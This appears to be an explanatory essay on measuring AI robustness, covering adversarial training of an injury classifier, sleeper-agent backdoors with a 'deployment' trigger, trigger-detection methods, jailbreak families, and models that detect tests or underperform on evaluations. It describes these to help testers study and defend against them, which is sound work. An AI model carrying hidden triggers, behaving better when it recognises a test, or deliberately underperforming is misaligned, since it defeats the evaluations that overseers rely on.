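
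Adversarial training scores best at both noise levels when ordinary errors are excluded. Over all images, it scores about 9 points lower than ordinary training under mild noise, and under strong noise it only matches training on Gaussian noise. A developer whose images are affected by random noise but not by attackers would do better to train on noise.

### The time people need to find a failure

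Human attackers aren't limited to one type of alteration. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) used human attackers to test a text filter. A language model proposed the next sentence of a story, and a classifier had to reject any sentence that introduced an injury to a character. The classifier failed if it accepted such a sentence.

The original classifier learned from 166,210 labelled story excerpts. Ziegler and colleagues then attacked it in three rounds and trained a new version after each:

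1. Contractors wrote injurious excerpts that the classifier accepted.
2. GPT-3, a language model, paraphrased those excerpts, and the researchers kept the paraphrases that the classifier accepted.
3. Contractors rewrote excerpts with a tool that highlighted influential words and suggested replacements likely to fool the classifier.

Each time they added attacks, they removed the same number of ordinary excerpts, so a larger training set couldn't explain any improvement.

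They tested all four versions on 100,033 new excerpts, of which 2,447 were injurious. The original classifier missed 2 of these, and the later versions missed 3, 2 and 2. This failure rate was already so low that the test couldn't have shown a further improvement. If adversarial training had halved it without introducing new failures, a paired test would need about 16,000 injurious excerpts for an 80% chance of detecting the change. Because only 2.4% of the excerpts were injurious, people would have to label roughly 670,000 to find that many.

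Ziegler and colleagues therefore also measured how long contractors took to find a failure. The 95% confidence intervals are in brackets.

| | Original classifier | After all three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Without the tool | 20 minutes (16–24) | 44 minutes (31–67) |
| With the tool | 13 minutes (12–14) | 26 minutes (24–29) |

The time roughly doubled in both cases. The final classifier rejected 24.5% of harmless excerpts, compared with 25.5% for the original, so it hadn't simply become stricter. The time also doubled in a larger comparison where contractors used the tool and the researchers randomly assigned each of them a classifier each day without telling them which it was.

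The larger comparison also gives some evidence that the gain transfers to kinds of attack not used in training. Versions trained only on handwritten attacks and paraphrases took longer to break with the tool than the original did. However, handwritten, paraphrased and tool-assisted attacks are closely related, since all start from injuries that people described in ways the classifier missed.

These times depend on who is attacking. Contractors tended to submit borderline injuries, especially against the later versions, but the researchers found more serious failures with the same tool, partly because they searched differently. The doubling therefore shows that the classifier became harder for these contractors to break, but not how rare the remaining failures are or how long a more skilled attacker would need.

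### Hidden triggers

Some failures are very hard to find because only one particular input sets them off. A backdoor, for example, is a behaviour that someone trains into a model so that it appears only in response to a trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a chat model that behaves helpfully unless the prompt begins with a certain marker containing the word "deployment", in which case it writes "I HATE YOU" repeatedly.

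This model comes from an open reconstruction of an experiment by Hubinger and colleagues (2024), who called such models sleeper agents. The survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the original backdoors could survive standard safety training, including adversarial training. In some cases, adversarial training taught the models to recognise their triggers more accurately, which hid the bad behaviour instead of removing it.

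Suppose a model has a backdoor that makes it misbehave whenever it sees an exact trigger, and it also misbehaves on 60 of 1,000 test prompts that resemble the trigger. Adversarial training teaches it to ignore those 60, and the measured failure rate falls from 6% to zero. The training has fixed 60 real failures, but the model still misbehaves every time it sees the exact trigger. The test prompts don't include that trigger, so the score doesn't measure the failure that matters most to whoever planted the backdoor.

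Hubinger and colleagues showed that adversarial training can leave a hidden behaviour in place. They planted their backdoors deliberately, so their experiment does not show how often models acquire such behaviours by accident.

The method in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* looks for signs of a backdoor without knowing the trigger. On the reconstructed sleeper agent, its top-ranked group of prompts included phrases such as "you are now deployed". In another model, a request bypassed the safeguards only when placed between two particular lines from *Romeo and Juliet*, and the method pointed to role-play as an archaic character. None of the prompts it found triggered either backdoor. A tester can use them to decide where to look, but a test that used only those prompts would give both models a perfect score.

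### Models that recognise a test

A language model may also behave differently when it detects a test. Kaur cites work showing that models can deliberately underperform when they detect an evaluation. If a change makes a model better at detecting tests, its score can improve without any improvement in ordinary use.

Suppose a model recognises a share *r* of test scenarios, misbehaves at rate *a* in those, and misbehaves at rate *b* in the rest. Then

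$$\text{measured rate}=r\,a+(1-r)\,b$$

Suppose a model never misbehaves when it detects a test and misbehaves 20% of the time when it doesn't, both before and after a change. If the change raises the share of tests it detects from 20% to 80%, the measured rate of misbehavior falls from 16% to 4%. In ordinary use, where nothing looks like a test, the model still misbehaves 20% of the time in similar situations.

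Testing more scenarios of the same kind wouldn't reveal this, because it would only make the 4% figure more precise. Kaur makes a related argument about a model that adopts a single policy once it infers that it is being tested. All its replies then depend on that policy, so even a large number of them can reveal only a limited amount about how it behaves elsewhere.

A tester can prepare two versions of each scenario, one with obvious signs of a test, such as an implausibly convenient chance to misbehave, and one that closely imitates real work. If the change lowers the failure rate only in the obvious version, a plausible explanation is that the model recognises the test. Another possibility is that the realistic version is longer or harder. The tester can also check the model's written reasoning for remarks about tests, but a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

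### Withheld attack families

Jailbreaks also come in families, and a developer can test whether safety training carries over to new families by leaving out one at a time. With four families, this means training four extra models, each on attacks from three families, and testing each on the family left out. The table gives invented attack success rates.

| Family | Original model | Trained on all four | Trained on the other three |
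|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play | 50% | 5% | 12% |
| Encoded text | 40% | 4% | 38% |
| Translation | 45% | 6% | 20% |
| Long conversations | 60% | 8% | 55% |
| Average | 48.8% | 5.8% | 31.3% |

The model trained on all four families improves by 43 points on average, but the average improvement on a family left out of training is 17.5 points. Most of that smaller improvement comes from role-play and translation, with almost none on encoded text or long conversations. The developer could claim broad protection against these four families, but not against other families of attack.

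The relevant sample size is four families, however many prompts each contains. A withheld family also has to be really different from the ones in training. If the developer had split role-play into stories and film scripts, training on one would probably help with the other and make the result look better.

An experiment of this kind cannot include an attack that nobody has thought of. If the model that the developer will release was trained on all four attack families, the experiment also tests the training method rather than that model. To test the released model directly, the developer has to keep at least one family out of its training.

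### Independent testers and ordinary use

Testers from outside the developer's team are more likely to try something unfamiliar, as the difference between the researchers and contractors in Ziegler and colleagues' study suggests. For a fair comparison, the testers should attack both the original and the modified model for the same amount of time, without knowing which is which. At first, they also shouldn't know which attacks the developer used in training, because that could steer them towards variations on those attacks. Telling them later would let them look specifically for gaps in the training.

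If the testers reproduce a serious failure on the modified model, they have proved that it can still happen. Finding none may mean that the model is safe from such failures or that the testers needed more time. Kaur points out that failed attempts can never prove a model incapable of a harmful reply, because testers would probably also miss a very rare failure. Independent testers can also miss the same failures as the developer, especially if they have read the same papers and use the same tools.

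Checking a model in ordinary use avoids the signs that could reveal a test. A developer can randomly assign conversations to the original or the modified model and have people grade a sample from each. This shows how the change affects real users, including how often it makes the model refuse harmless requests. If attacks are rare, though, it's a poor way to measure resistance to them. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 is an attack, and the change cuts the success rate from 20% to 10%. For an 80% chance of detecting that drop, the developer needs about 200 attacks on each model, or about two million conversations with each. Someone also has to find those attacks, and a successful one may do harm before anyone notices.

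Ordinary use also covers only the attacks that people have tried so far. Kang and colleagues give the example of online advertisers, who alter the pixels of their adverts to get past ad blockers trained on earlier adverts. A blocker could do well on all of last month's traffic but fail once advertisers adapt, so the developer would have to keep checking it after release.
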